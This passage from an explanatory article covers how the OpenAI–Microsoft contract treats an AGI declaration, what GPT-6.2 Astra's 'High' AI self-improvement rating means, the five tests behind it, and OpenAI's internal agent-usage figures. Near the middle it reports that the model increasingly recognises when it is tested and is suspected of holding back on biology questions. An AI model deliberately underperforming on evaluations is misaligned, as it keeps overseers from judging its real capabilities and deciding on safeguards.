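- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
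- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI.

OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to want AGI early, and Microsoft had one to want it late, but neither company could decide alone whether it had arrived. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or say which definition they would use.

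In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes. Microsoft's licence still lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through other cloud companies. Astra's launch post lists both Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. The large payments no longer depend on the panel, though some smaller right may, since the full contract isn't public.

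This affects how to read OpenAI's statements. By saying in August 2025 that GPT-5 wasn't AGI, the company was giving up a possible claim against Microsoft, or perhaps avoiding a fight during negotiations. Brockman's statement a year later that AGI had arrived didn't trigger any payment. The remaining incentive was publicity, when OpenAI wanted investors and customers to think it was ahead.

No government decides whether AGI has arrived. The EU, California and New York identify the models they regulate largely by training compute, so a laboratory's legal duties don't change when someone declares AGI.

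### What GPT-6.2 Astra's self-improvement rating means

OpenAI has its own scale for how well its models do AI research, an ability many people associate with AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol falls below that level. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High.

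Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that an ordinary chat model, the GPT-6.2 that paying ChatGPT users received the following week, also reaches the High rating.

OpenAI compares the High level to giving every researcher a very capable engineering assistant. The next level in its 2025 framework, Critical, means fully automated AI research. A model would reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by enabling a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI hasn't claimed that any model has reached Critical.

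thezvi lists the five tests behind the rating. The model has to:

- find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, using their code and logs
- write a small program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip
- reduce the time it takes to train a small language model
- improve an existing model with a fixed budget
- compete with reference solutions on machine learning problems

All five tests give the model a defined problem with a result that someone can check, and none requires it to choose which problem is worth working on. thezvi thinks the tests are too narrow to give a great picture alone, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside OpenAI. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested, and thezvi suspects that it held back on some biology questions. If it did the same on research tasks, the rating would understate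 its ability.

OpenAI's own use of AI shows a similar limit. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), its staff were logging 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work, but seldom used agents for high-level planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own.

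| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, though agents could be this valuable and still need people to direct them.

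The October figures predate GPT-6.2, which may do better. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI in the charter's sense arrived with GPT-6 Astra in September. AI research is done on computers, much of it is easy to check, and laboratories have strong reasons to automate it. If agents still failed to finish most half-day tasks alone in AI research, it is unlikely that they outperformed people at most other valuable work.
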